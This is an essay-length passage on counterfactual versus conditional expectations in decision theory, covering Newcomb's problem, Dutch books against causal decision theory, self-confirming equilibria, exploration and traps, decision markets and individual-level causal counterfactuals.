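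In 2020 Demski used a betting argument to defend a much stronger rule about counterfactuals than the one he proposed for conditions that come true. He argued that an agent's counterfactual expectation for an action must equal its conditional expectation, because otherwise a bookmaker can take money from the agent.

In most choices, an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations already agree. For example, a hospital that decides to treat everyone learns nothing about any patient from that decision. The expectations differ when an agent's choice is evidence about something the choice doesn't affect.

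### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* gives a version with small payoffs. An agent may take only a large box ("one-boxing") or take both the large box and a small one containing $1 ("two-boxing"). A perfect predictor has already put $10 in the large box if it predicted one-boxing, and left it empty otherwise.

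| | Large box contains $10 | Large box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the large box only | $10 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $11 | $1 |

*Evidential decision theory* ranks actions by their conditional expectations. The agent should expect $10 if it learns that it one-boxes and $1 if it learns that it two-boxes, so it should one-box.

*Causal decision theory* ranks actions by their counterfactual expectations. Nothing the agent does now will change whether the money is in the large box. Let *p* be the agent's probability that it will one-box, which is also its probability that the large box is full. One-boxing is then worth 10*p* dollars and two-boxing is worth 1 + 10*p*, so two-boxing is better by $1 whatever *p* is. Kment also argues in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that if you could see into the large box, you would take both boxes whatever you saw, so you already know what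 a better-informed version of yourself would do.

If *p* is 0.5, the causal value of one-boxing is $5, the average of the $10 in a full box and the $0 in an empty one. But with a perfect predictor, nobody one-boxes and finds the large box empty. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) attributes the losses in its Dutch book, which concerns a different puzzle, to the way causal decision theory lets outcomes the agent knows to be impossible influence the agent's decision.

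### Buying a bet and selling it back

Demski's bookmaker makes two offers. Let U be the amount the agent gets from the boxes. Just before the agent chooses, the bookmaker offers a bet that returns U − 5 if the agent one-boxes and nothing if it two-boxes. At this point the agent predicts its own choice as it would predict anything else. It expects that if it one-boxes, U will be 10 and the bet will return 5. It gives one-boxing a probability of 0.5, so it values the bet at 2.5 and is happy to pay 2 for it.

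As the agent then chooses between one-boxing and two-boxing, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for 1. The agent can accept or refuse with either choice, so it has four options, which it compares by their counterfactual expectations. If it were to one-box, it would expect a U of 5, so the bet would return 5 − 5 = 0. If it were to two-box, the bet would be void. The bet looks worthless either way, so the agent sells it. It paid 2 for the bet and received 1, so it loses 1 whether it one-boxes or two-boxes.

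The same method works if an action's counterfactual expectation is too high. The agent expects 6 from two-boxing by the causal calculation and 1 by the conditional one, so the bookmaker can sell it a bet that returns 6 − U if it two-boxes. The bookmaker needs only the agent's probability and its two expectations, which the agent also knows, and doesn't need to know what the agent will choose or what is in the boxes.

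An agent that foresees the second offer might refuse the first, since it would be paying 2 for something it will sell for 1. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) raises this problem for a similar scheme. The bookmaker can avoid it by making the second offer whether or not the agent has bought anything, as Demski did in an earlier version of the argument. The bookmaker then offers the agent 1 in return for a promise to pay U − 5 if it one-boxes. An agent that has bought nothing will still accept this while it is choosing, because it expects the promise to cost it nothing. Beforehand, it can foresee that accepting will lose it 1.5 on average, since it gains 1 and has an even chance of paying 5. If it also buys the first bet, it will lose only 1. So it buys, even though an agent that turned down both offers would lose nothing.

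The most the agent will pay for the bet is the probability of the action multiplied by the gap between the two expectations. For one-boxing, this is p × (10 − 10p):

| Probability of one-boxing | Counterfactual expectation | Conditional expectation | Value of the bet beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.099 |

The bookmaker can't take more than the amount in the last column from one such bet. When one-boxing is very likely, the two expectations nearly agree, so there is little to take. When it is very unlikely, they differ greatly, but the bet will probably be void. Demski suggests that an agent with limited reasoning power, which has to accept some small losses anyway, could therefore keep a larger gap between the two expectations for unlikely actions, and for longer.

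### Agents that know what they will do

If the probability of one-boxing is zero, the bet is worth nothing and the argument doesn't apply. Causal decision theorists can therefore reply that an agent that follows their theory, and knows that it does, can work out that two-boxing is better by $1 and become certain that it will two-box. Its counterfactual expectation for two-boxing is then 1 + 0 = 1, the same as its conditional expectation. The two theories still differ about one-boxing, but the agent won't bet on something it is sure it won't do. On the usual definition, its conditional expectation for one-boxing is undefined.

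Demski accepts that the argument doesn't apply to such an agent, but he doubts that many agents are like this. Working out what one will do takes time, and a realistic agent usually remains a little unsure. He also points out that a theory of rational choice is meant to give good advice to everyone, including agents that are unsure whether they will follow it. Causal decision theorists rely on this idea when they criticise evidential decision theory for its advice in situations that its followers would hardly ever be in.

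Alex Mennen objected that it matters where the uncertainty comes from. Some learning agents occasionally act at random to try every action. Suppose an agent always intends to two-box, but a random device makes it one-box 1 time in 100, and the predictor foresees this too. The counterfactual expectation for one-boxing is 0.1, so the bet returns 9.9 if the agent one-boxes. The agent buys the bet for 0.08 and plans to two-box and sell the bet back for 0.04. In 99 cases out of 100 it does this and loses 0.04. In the other case, the device makes it one-box without selling, and it gains 9.82. On average it gains almost 0.06. The agent was right to plan to sell, because the bet pays only when the device overrides that plan.

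Demski replied that although this agent isn't certain to lose money, causal decision theory still gives it bad advice. The theory ranks one-boxing and selling the bet above one-boxing and keeping it, and anyone who followed that advice would give up 9.9. This is true, but it is a weaker result than a Dutch book against the agent. The original argument works best for an agent that might one-box *on purpose*.

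A similar difficulty arises when an action would be a sign that something had gone wrong. The commenter Diffractor imagined an agent that prefers the left path to the right one and would go right only if a cosmic ray had scrambled its workings. The agent's counterfactual expectation for going right is −10. Its conditional expectation is −1,010, because being hit by a cosmic ray lowers the value by another 1,000. A bet large enough to make going right attractive would undermine the example, because going right would then be a sensible choice rather than a sign of damage.

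So the bets must not alter the choice. In the Newcomb example they don't, because selling the bet adds 1 to every option. For the cosmic ray example, Demski proposed shrinking the bets until they were too small to affect the choice. The agent is still certain to lose, but only 0.9 millionths of a unit, which seems a weak reason to change its beliefs.

Another objection is that causal decision theory is about how to choose and needn't cover what to believe. On this view, the agent still believes it will get 10 if it one-boxes, and uses the figure of 5 only to pick an action. But selling the bet is part of the action it picks, so if it uses the 5 to choose between boxes, it must also use it to decide whether to sell, or explain why different parts of one choice should follow different rules.

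Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't always favour one-boxing. Suppose the predictor knows no more than the agent does about what the agent will choose. The agent then learns nothing more about the large box from its choice, so its conditional expectations also favour two-boxing. Demski says that people who expect evidential decision theory to one-box in such cases often overlook this.

### Losing money to a seller of boxes

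Oesterheld and Conitzer's argument uses a purchase rather than bets on what the agent will do. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both think her prediction has a 75% chance of being right.

Whichever box he buys contains the money only if she was wrong, so it is worth 75 cents on average, and he loses an average of 25 cents. An evidential decision theorist would therefore buy nothing. But a causal decision theorist reasons that the contents of the boxes are already fixed and at least one box must contain $3, since the seller can't have predicted that he would buy both. The probabilities that the two boxes are full therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of 50% or more and is worth at least $1.50. He buys it, expecting to gain at least 50 cents.

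Becoming certain of what he will do wouldn't help this buyer. If he were sure he would buy the left box, he would conclude that the right one was probably full and want it instead.

Oesterheld and Conitzer turn the expected loss into a certain one by adding an earlier choice. On Monday, after the prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday if the sale goes ahead, and on Monday he expects, as an outsider would, to lose 25 cents on average from that purchase. So he pays the 20 cents, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

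The seller doesn't have to be a very good predictor. If she is right 60% of the time, she can put $2.20 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer thinks at least one box is worth $1.10 or more, but the one he buys is worth only 88 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a computer program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people and had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. The buyer could toss a coin to make himself unpredictable, but a seller who saw him do so could take the money out of both boxes.

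They call the scenario a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox causal decision theory. It doesn't show that the two expectations must be equal, because the buyer could instead change how he chooses. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that he could use a range of probabilities for each box and judge each option by its worst expected payoff across that range. He would then buy nothing but still two-box in Newcomb's problem. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) argues that in similar cases, causal decision theory recommends the risky option only to people who don't mind risk. The buyer could lose $1 on an empty box, so he could decline if he dislikes risk enough.

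One of the philosopher Arif Ahmed's examples, which Kment discusses, needs neither a predictor nor a bookmaker. You are certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything you do. You have to bet on whether they have determined that you will keep your arm down, and you place the bet by raising your arm or keeping it down:

| | They determine that you keep it down | They don't |
|---|---|---|
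| You raise your arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
| You keep it down | win $1 | lose $10 |

You can't affect the past or the laws, and raising your arm pays $9 more in either column, so under the usual form of causal decision theory you should raise it. But if you raise it, the past and the laws can't have determined that you would keep it down, so you are certain to lose $1, whereas you are certain to win $1 if you keep it down.

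Kment agrees with Ahmed that you should keep your arm down, but he doesn't want to give up counterfactual expectations altogether. He proposes using conditional expectations under the assumption that facts beyond your influence determine your action, and counterfactual ones under the assumption that they don't. The value of an option is then an average of the two, weighted by how likely you think each assumption is. On this proposal, it isn't always a mistake for the two expectations to differ.

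### Whether a loss over two choices is irrational

Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?* makes the most direct criticism of these Dutch books and discusses another of Ahmed's examples. Pressing a button costs you $1 if a reliable predictor predicted that you would press it, and wins you $1 if the predictor predicted that you wouldn't. Not pressing it pays nothing. Afterwards you may bet that the prediction was right, which wins 50 cents if it was and loses $1.50 if it wasn't. If you press the button and take the bet, you lose 50 cents whether or not the prediction was right.

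You trust the predictor, so you expect to take the bet. Suppose you think there is a 70% chance that the predictor predicted you would press. By the causal calculation, not pressing is then worth 0.7 × (−1.50) + 0.3 × 0.50 = −90 cents, while pressing is worth −50 cents. It seems you should press and accept the certain loss.

Schwarz answers that the 70% can only be your starting point. Because you think the predictor is reliable, your belief about the prediction has to change as you make up your mind. If you settle on not pressing, you will be confident that the predictor foresaw this and that you will win 50 cents. This is the best stable conclusion you could reach, and under his version of causal decision theory, you should reach it. He concedes that versions which allow any stable conclusion may permit the loss, although he doubts even this.

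The same reasoning would protect a causal decision theorist from Demski's bookmaker in Newcomb's problem, because she would end up certain of two-boxing and the bets would be worthless. But it wouldn't always help. If the button comes without the later bet, Schwarz thinks you should remain undecided about pressing it. You then think pressing is equally likely to win or lose $1, so its counterfactual expectation is 0. But if you learned that you had pressed it, you would expect to have lost $1. The two expectations differ by the full stake, and each action has a probability of one half, so the bookmaker's bets would no longer be worthless.

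Schwarz offers another defence for such cases in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, where he argues that an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its later choices like somebody else's. Two people can each make the best choice available and still end up worse off than if they had both chosen differently, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If the same can happen to one person at two different times, a loss over both choices doesn't show that either was irrational.

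Not every Dutch book reveals a fault, and philosophers disagree about which ones do. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, proposes a test that accepts the Dutch book for the laws of probability but rejects the one for Reflection, a principle that links what people believe now to what they expect to believe later. Demski's argument also depends on a link between the agent's views before and during the choice, which he defends by pointing out that the agent learns nothing in between. Oesterheld and Conitzer likewise find no event between Monday and Tuesday that would justify a change of view. This seems a fair challenge to Schwarz, whose defence also doesn't address their simpler scenario, in which the buyer makes only one choice and, once he has paid, still expects to lose money.

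### Which theory makes its followers richer

An older argument for evidential decision theory is that people who one-box leave with more money. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, replies with a game in which evidentialists do worse. A player sees how a fair coin lands and announces "up" or "down". A demon who has accurately predicted the player's strategy, but hasn't seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. If the announcement tells him nothing, he guesses at random. The player's payoffs are:

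| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone says "up". After tails, an evidentialist says "down", because she expects 44 if she says "down", which the demon will have foreseen, and an average of 34 if she says "up". But the demon can then tell from her announcement how the coin landed, so she gets only 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. A follower of Dmitri Gallow's version of causal decision theory says "up" after tails too. The demon learns nothing from this and has to guess, so the player averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

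If we lower the 400 to 50, the evidentialist's average is still 42 and the other player's falls to 39.5. Yet neither player considers that payoff when deciding what to say after tails, the only point where they differ. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists can't consistently use average winnings to argue for their theory, since which theory wins more depends on the game. Comparing average winnings therefore can't settle which expectation is right. This doesn't refute Demski's argument, which is about a guaranteed loss that the agent could have avoided by refusing two bets.

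### Keeping two expectations that agree

If the two expectations must always be equal, an agent might as well keep only the conditional one. Demski thinks this would be a mistake because of a problem described in *Troll Bridge*, whose results he credits to Sam Eisenstat. An agent gains 10 if it crosses a bridge safely and 0 if it stays on its side, but a troll will blow up the bridge, and the agent will lose 10, if it crosses for a bad reason such as a flaw in its logic. An agent that relies on conditional expectations and accepts whatever it can prove will find a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, so it refuses to cross, even if it thinks a flaw is extremely unlikely and it would lose only a millionth of a unit in the explosion. The proof works only because the agent would treat it as a decisive reason not to cross. The proof fails if the agent has a separate counterfactual expectation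 that can stay at 10 even supposing such a proof exists. The agent's conditional expectation can then be 10 as well. Demski therefore wants the two expectations to agree in every real situation but be able to differ in hypothetical ones. He admits that he hasn't yet constructed a theory that does this.

### What the payoffs leave open

In Newcomb's problem, both sides always agree about the payoff the agent receives. They disagree only about what the other choice would have brought:

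| What happens | If the contents of the box stay fixed | If the predictor is still right |
|---|---|---|
| The agent one-boxes and gets $10 | two-boxing would have given $11 | two-boxing would have given $1 |
| The agent two-boxes and gets $1 | one-boxing would have given $0 | one-boxing would have given $10 |

Both columns are based on facts about the territory. The money was in the box before the agent chose, and the predictor is always right. In the circuits, the supply determined whether the voltage or the current would stay the same, and anyone could check this by swapping the resistor. But the agent can't take one box and also find out what it would have got by taking both, so two agents could have maps that match the boxes, the predictor and every payoff, and still give different values to the choice not taken. No payoff the agent receives will contradict the $11, so if Demski's argument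 works, the objection to the $11 is that it fits badly with the agent's other expectations.

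## Counterfactuals that are never tested

A firm is thinking of opening a shop in a town where a rival has the only one. The firm would make $3 million a year if the rival shared the market, and lose $2 million a year if the rival started a price war. It thinks a price war is 90% likely, so it expects to lose $1.5 million a year by entering (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3), and it stays out. In fact the rival would share the market, because sharing would earn it $2 million a year and a price war would cost it $1 million.

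The mistake costs the firm $3 million a year. A rough correction would be enough, since entering looks worthwhile once the firm puts the chance of a price war below 60%. But the firm gets no evidence that it is wrong. It stays out every year, earns nothing from the town and sees no price war, as it expected.

### Beliefs that confirm themselves

Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*). Each player does what is best given its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. They can be wrong about how the others would respond to moves that nobody makes. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, players' beliefs must also be right about those responses.

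Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, point out that with two players, self-confirming equilibrium and Nash equilibrium usually allow the same outcomes. The rival could really be planning a price war, and the plan would cost it nothing as long as the firm stayed out. The firm's belief would then be true, and staying out would be a Nash equilibrium. But carrying out the plan would leave the rival $3 million a year worse off than sharing, so it is easier to believe that the firm has made a mistake.

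The firm might be able to correct its belief without entering. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) note that self-confirming equilibrium doesn't account for what players could infer from each other's payoffs. If the firm knew the rival's costs, it could work out that the rival would rather share than fight. Wentworth's reply works well here, since the firm can use its general knowledge of how shops make money to correct its prediction about an option it has never taken. But the inference is only as good as that knowledge. A rival with shops in 20 other towns might fight in this one to discourage the firm from entering the rest.

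### Optimists and pessimists

The central bank in Lucas's argument was too optimistic about a new policy. If it adopted a 5% inflation target, it would eventually see that output had not risen. Fudenberg and Levine contrast this with a bank that is too pessimistic. Their bank gets 2 points for low unemployment and 1 for low inflation. Unemployment will be low whatever it does, so it could get all 3 points by choosing low inflation. But it believes that low inflation would cause high unemployment, leaving it with only 1 point, so it chooses high inflation and gets 2. (They give its total as 1, but their own figures add up to 2.) It then sees the low unemployment it expected, so it has no reason to change its mind.

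A partial experiment can be more misleading than none. In another of their examples, two countries each grant a monopoly to a foreign investor. The investment in each country is worth 3 to the country and the investor together, and would be worth 4 if the investor had to compete. When one country stops granting monopolies, the investor moves all its money to the other, and the first gets nothing. Anyone who studied this would conclude that a country needs monopolies to attract investment, which is correct if only one country changes its policy. If both countries changed together, the investor would stay and the investment in each country would be worth 4.

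Fudenberg and Levine expect untested beliefs to matter less where people constantly make small changes. A shop that adjusts its prices every week will probably find out whether slightly higher prices would bring in more money. But it won't learn from these adjustments what would happen if it switched to selling by subscription.

Laboratory experiments with the ultimatum game give some evidence about how much these mistakes cost. In the game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. A responder who rejects $2 out of $10 knows that she is giving up $2, but a proposer who offers $5 to someone who would have accepted $4 loses $1 without finding out. In the experiments, the losses that proposers didn't know about were three to five times as large as the losses that responders knowingly accepted. The subjects typically played only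 about ten rounds, so they had little opportunity to learn how often people reject a low offer. People with more practice might lose less.

### The payoff from the other choice

The firm would learn the truth if it entered, but an agent in a repeated version of Newcomb's problem can try both options and still keep a belief that seems to conflict with the predictor's accuracy. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* presents this case and treats the agent's expectations as prices in a market. Traders with different hypotheses bet against each other, and those who predict well gain money and influence over the prices.

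Suppose the agent is equally likely to take the large box alone or both boxes. A "causal" trader thinks that the contents of the large box don't depend on the choice. A "predictor" trader thinks that the prediction will match whatever the agent does. They expect these payoffs:

| | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal trader | $5 | $6 |
| Predictor trader | $10 | $1 |

The causal trader has most of the money, so a claim to the payoff from one-boxing is priced near $5 and a claim to the payoff from two-boxing near $6. The agent is still undecided because it thinks one-boxing might teach it something worth about $1 in later rounds. The predictor trader buys the one-boxing claim for $5 and sells the two-boxing claim for $6.

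The agent one-boxes and gets $10, so the claim that the predictor trader bought has gained $5. Nobody sees what two-boxing would have paid. The rule that a counterfactual must agree with what happens when its condition is true therefore doesn't apply, and the market has to settle the claim about two-boxing by its own standards. The $10 payoff shows that the large box was full, and the causal trader's hypothesis implies that two-boxing would then have paid $11. The claim that the predictor trader sold for $6 is therefore worth $11, and the trader has lost the $5 it gained.

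If the agent two-boxes instead, it gets $1, and the market concludes that one-boxing would have paid nothing. The predictor trader again gains $5 on one claim and loses $5 on the other. It was right about the payoff of whichever action the agent took, but it never gets richer, so its predictions never gain influence. The agent can one-box, receive $10 and believe forever that it would have received $11 by two-boxing.

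Demski leaves open whether a trader like this would break even in general or slowly lose its money. A causal decision theorist would deny that anything has gone wrong, since $11 is the right answer on that theory. Demski objects that, because of how the agent learns, no evidence can change the $11 answer, not even a long record in which the predictor is always right.

### Refunding the bet

As a remedy, he proposes cancelling a bet if its condition turns out to be false, as a bookmaker refunds a bet on a horse that doesn't run. Whether the agent one-boxes or two-boxes, the predictor trader then keeps the $5 it made on that action, and its bet on the other action is void. Its expectations of $10 and $1 therefore gradually take over the market.

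The refunds don't show what two-boxing would have paid in a round when the agent one-boxed. They only prevent the majority from settling the bets on untested claims in its own favour. The predictor trader's view of the untaken action gains influence because the same hypothesis keeps doing well on the actions the agent does take. People usually decide what to believe about untried options in a similar way, but this only works if the rival hypotheses disagree about something that happens.

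Demski has not fully worked out the proposal. Refundable bets are usually built by combining ordinary bets, and an agent that can prove what follows from an action will then price the combination according to the proof. That brings back the *Troll Bridge* problem, in which the agent's own reasoning convinces it not to cross a safe bridge. He wants a new kind of bet that such a proof doesn't automatically affect, which would mean giving up the standard definition of conditional probability as a ratio. He and his colleagues thought someone might already have worked out something similar, but they couldn't quickly reconstruct it. The agent would probably also need a rule that stops it from becoming certain it won't take some action, because otherwise bets on that action would always be refunded.

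Sam Eisenstat once defended the agent that believes in the $11. The agent might think that the predictor fills the box only when the agent one-boxes as an experiment, and would leave it empty if the agent one-boxed for the money. No experiment could refute this, since the box is full in every experiment. Demski agrees that learning would be impossible if the world were like that, but he doesn't think this justifies a learning method that never lets an agent give up that belief.

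### Trying an option to find out

An agent may choose an option it expects to be worse because of what it could learn. Suppose the firm thinks that the rival would respond to it in the same way every year, and that it could leave after one year at no extra cost. Let δ be the value today of a dollar next year. By entering, the firm has a 90% chance of losing $2 million once and a 10% chance of making $3 million every year from now on. In millions of dollars, this is worth

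−0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3/(1 − δ)

The total is positive if δ is above 5/6, or about 0.83. A firm that puts this much weight on the future should enter even though it expects a price war, and it will then discover its mistake. But if it starts out 99% sure of a price war, δ has to be above 0.985, because a firm that is more confident in its false belief expects to learn less by testing it.

Fudenberg and Levine simulated a similar choice. An agent chooses again and again between a familiar option that pays 0 and a new one that either pays 1 or loses 1. It has some initial idea of the new option's average payoff, revises this as it gains experience, and stops when it no longer thinks that trying the option is worthwhile. The last two columns show how much of the time the agent uses the better option, with later periods counting for less:

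| Average payoff the agent expects from the new option | Actual average | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.2 | 0% | 50.6% |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 10.2% | 39.2% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 6.1% | 47.5% |

An agent that is too optimistic about a new option always returns to the familiar one eventually, but an agent that is too pessimistic may never try the new option at all. In the second row, the new option would pay off three times out of four, but even the more patient agent never learns this.

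Trying an option doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn the truth about it. In the first row, the more patient agent gives up if the new option loses the first time, which has a 40% chance of happening. If the option wins, later losses can still make the agent give up. The rule that Fudenberg and Levine used implies that the agent will eventually abandon the better option about two times in three. It then gets no more evidence about that option, so it never goes back. The agent ends up with a false belief even though it followed the best policy given its initial beliefs.

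Beliefs about more remote possibilities are harder to correct. Fudenberg and Levine report that very patient players will experiment enough to learn what follows one departure from their usual behaviour, but can keep false beliefs about what follows two. The firm might find out how the rival responds to a new shop, but it would rarely be able to learn how the rival would respond if the new shop then halved its prices. In most years, the answer would also be of little use to the firm.

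### Actions nobody can undo

The experiment was attractive partly because the firm could leave after a bad year. Suppose instead that a price war would bankrupt the firm and cost it an existing business worth $50 million. Entering once is then worthwhile only if δ is above 0.993.

Demski objects to making an agent try every action at random now and then, because if there were a button that destroyed the world, the agent would eventually press it. With a 1 in 1,000 chance each day, it would have a 63% chance of pressing the button within 1,000 days and a 99% chance within 5,000. He would rather the agent experiment only when it thinks the information is worth the risk.

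The drawback is a weaker guarantee that the agent will learn. Demski thinks that proving the agent ends up with accurate expectations about its actions would require assuming that the world contains no traps, meaning actions that do permanent damage, and that the agent is nearly certain of this. Without those assumptions, he hopes to show that the agent explores everything except what it thinks is too dangerous.

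An agent that wrongly believes a harmless button would destroy the world will never press it, and given its beliefs, it is right not to. But pressing the button might be enormously beneficial, in which case an accurate belief about it would be extremely useful. The only direct way to get that belief is to press the button, which the agent has good reason not to do.

It could still learn from somebody who knows what the button does. Demski suggests that a person supervising an artificial agent could warn it about traps and correct any of its counterfactual expectations that look very wrong. The person wouldn't want to comment on every option in every decision, and would need to know where the traps are.

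### Paying for predictions about every option

A decision maker who asks other people what would happen needs them to answer honestly. The economist Robin Hanson proposed getting these answers from a *decision market*, in which people bet on how each option would turn out before anybody chooses one. Bets on the rejected options are void, as in Demski's remedy.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, explains what can go wrong. A manager will hire one of two developers and wants the one who is more likely to finish a project on time. The market currently gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert knows that A's chance is really 70% and that the market is right about B. Suppose he receives $1,000 times any improvement he makes in the Brier score of the forecast for whoever gets the job, and pays if he makes it worse.

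If the forecaster is honest, the manager hires B, and the forecaster earns nothing because he has not improved the forecast for B. If he says that B has only a 50% chance, the manager hires A, the worse developer. Nobody will score his lie about B, and his correction to the forecast for A removes an error of 0.1, which earns him $10 on average (0.1² × $1,000).

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first formalized this problem in 2010. According to Chen and colleagues, Othman and Sandholm showed that if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can make honesty the best strategy for every forecaster in the market.

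Chen and colleagues solve the problem by giving every option some chance and adjusting the payments. If the decision maker takes an option with probability π, she multiplies the payments for it by 1/π. On average a forecaster then receives

π × (1/π) × (value of the improvement) = value of the improvement

for each option, however likely the decision maker is to take it. Suppose the manager hires the developer with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other one 1% of the time. If the expert is honest, there is a 1% chance that she will hire A, and she will then pay him 100 times as much. His correction is worth 0.01 × 100 × $10 = $10. If he lies about B, his correction to A's forecast is still worth $10, but there is now a 1% chance that she will hire B. The lie puts the forecast for B wrong by 0.3, which costs him $90 at the normal rate and $9,000 at 100 times that rate, or $90 on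 average. He expects to lose $80 by lying and to gain $10 by being honest.

They also prove that no system of payments works if the decision maker might give some option no chance of being chosen. If two experts agree about every option except one that nobody will take, both expect the same payment for any given report, because nothing that happens will bear on their disagreement. So no system of payments can give each of them a reason to report their own belief instead of the other's. This result bears strongly on whether usefulness keeps counterfactual beliefs accurate, since it covers every way of rewarding the experts for their reports.

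A small chance is enough in principle, but it makes the rewards very large. If the market for A opened at 60%, somebody could lower the forecast to 0% and turn out to be right. This would improve the score by 0.36, so the manager would owe $360 at the normal rate. At π = 0.01 she would owe $36,000, and at π = 0.001, $360,000. The closer she comes to always hiring the better developer, the more she could lose. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that passes the risk to a third party.

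Even with insurance, the manager has to keep her word. If the random draw selects A, she would rather ignore it and hire B. Chen and colleagues admit that hiring the slower developer at random is "simply not credible behavior". If the experts don't expect her to do it, they have the same reason to lie as before. Decision markets also don't help with the button, because nobody would agree to give an option that might be catastrophic a 1% chance of being chosen.

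### Whether this patient would have recovered

The manager could hire A for the next project and see how he does. But a patient can't both take a treatment and go without it during the same illness. A randomised trial can establish that 70% of patients recover with the treatment and 50% without it, but not how many of them recover only because of it. Here are two groups of 100 patients that would produce the same trial results:

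| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would recover either way | 50 | 20 |
| Would recover only if treated | 20 | 50 |
| Would recover only if *not* treated | 0 | 30 |
| Would not recover either way | 30 | 0 |

In each group, 70 patients would recover if everyone had the treatment and 50 would recover if nobody did. A larger trial would measure these two numbers more precisely but would not distinguish between the groups. In general, if the recovery rates are p₁ with the treatment and p₀ without it, then

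max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share who recover only if treated ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

The share of patients who would recover with the treatment but not without it can't be smaller than the difference between the two recovery rates, because these patients account for the extra recoveries. It also can't be larger than the share who recover with the treatment or the share who fail to recover without it, because these patients belong to both groups. If the recovery rate is 0.7 with the treatment and 0.5 without it, the share can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5.

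Philip Dawid argued in 2000 that decisions don't need this number. A doctor who wants as many patients as possible to recover should compare 70% with 50%, and will make the same choice for both groups. He also objected to what he called fatalism, the assumption that each patient already has a fixed response to each option. If recovery is partly a matter of chance, there may be no such response, as with the coin that nobody tossed.

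His critics, including Pearl, reply that people do ask such questions and sometimes have to act on the answers. Suppose a patient fails to recover after a doctor negligently leaves him untreated, and a court will award damages if the treatment would more likely than not have saved him. Of every 100 untreated patients, 50 don't recover. The treatment would have saved 20 of those 50, or 40%, in group 1 and all 50 in group 2. If the doctor's negligence was unrelated to the type of patient, the probability that treatment would have saved him is between 40% and 100%, so the court can't determine from the trial which side should win.

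Knowledge of how the treatment works might provide other evidence about a single patient, even though nobody can run the comparison on him. If doctors understand the treatment well enough to say that it never prevents a recovery, the patients must be like group 1, and the claim fails.

Dawid distinguished questions about the causes of a known outcome from questions about the effects of a possible action, and his argument is more convincing for choices not yet made. Even courts could do without the missing number if the law aimed only to make doctors take enough care. They would just need to know that leaving 100 patients untreated means 20 fewer recoveries, which is true of both groups. They need the number because the law also aims to compensate the people harmed by negligence, and only them.

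Critics also say that the share of patients who recover only if treated matters for choosing whom to treat. Suppose a genetic test divides the patients into two equal halves. In the first half, everybody recovers with the treatment and 20% recover without it. In the second, 40% recover with it and 80% without it. If a hospital treats only the first half, 90% of all its patients recover. The test also narrows the range for the share who recover only if treated, from between 20% and 50% to between 40% and 50%. But the example supports Dawid, because the hospital needs only the recovery rates in each half to decide whom to treat, and it can get those from an ordinary trial.

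The unobservable number affects the choice if a doctor thinks it is worse to prevent a recovery than to fail to bring one about. Suppose she adds one point for each recovery the treatment causes and subtracts two for each one it prevents. Treating everyone in group 1 scores 20. Treating everyone in group 2 scores 50 − 60 = −10, so she would leave them untreated. Many people would find her attitude reasonable. Yet the same number of patients recover in both groups, and nothing that she or the patients will ever observe depends on which group they are.

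### What an experiment can sample

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: what one will observe, what would happen under an intervention, and what would have happened to the same individuals if something had been different. The question before the court belongs to the third level. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it, in slightly different notation, as P(Y = 1 under do(X = 1) | X = 0, Y = 0), where X is the treatment and Y is recovery. The paper explains that this expression refers to two worlds, one in which the patient goes without the treatment and one in which he has it, so one can't express it in terms of observations and interventions alone.

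In 2022 Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved the *causal hierarchy theorem*, which says that answers at one level almost never determine the answers at the next. For almost every causal model, another model agrees with it about everything at the lower level but disagrees about something at the higher one. The two groups of patients illustrate this for interventions and individual counterfactuals. The exceptions have zero probability of coming up if one picks a model at random. In one such exception, every patient recovers with the treatment and half recover without it, so exactly half would recover only because of it.

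The theorem covers only what follows from the data, and someone who knows more about the mechanism can often say more. Individual counterfactuals are still constrained because, as *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) notes, they must add up to the right results for interventions. Both groups meet this requirement, since each gives 70 recoveries with the treatment and 50 without it. The limits of 0.2 and 0.5 come from having to match these totals.

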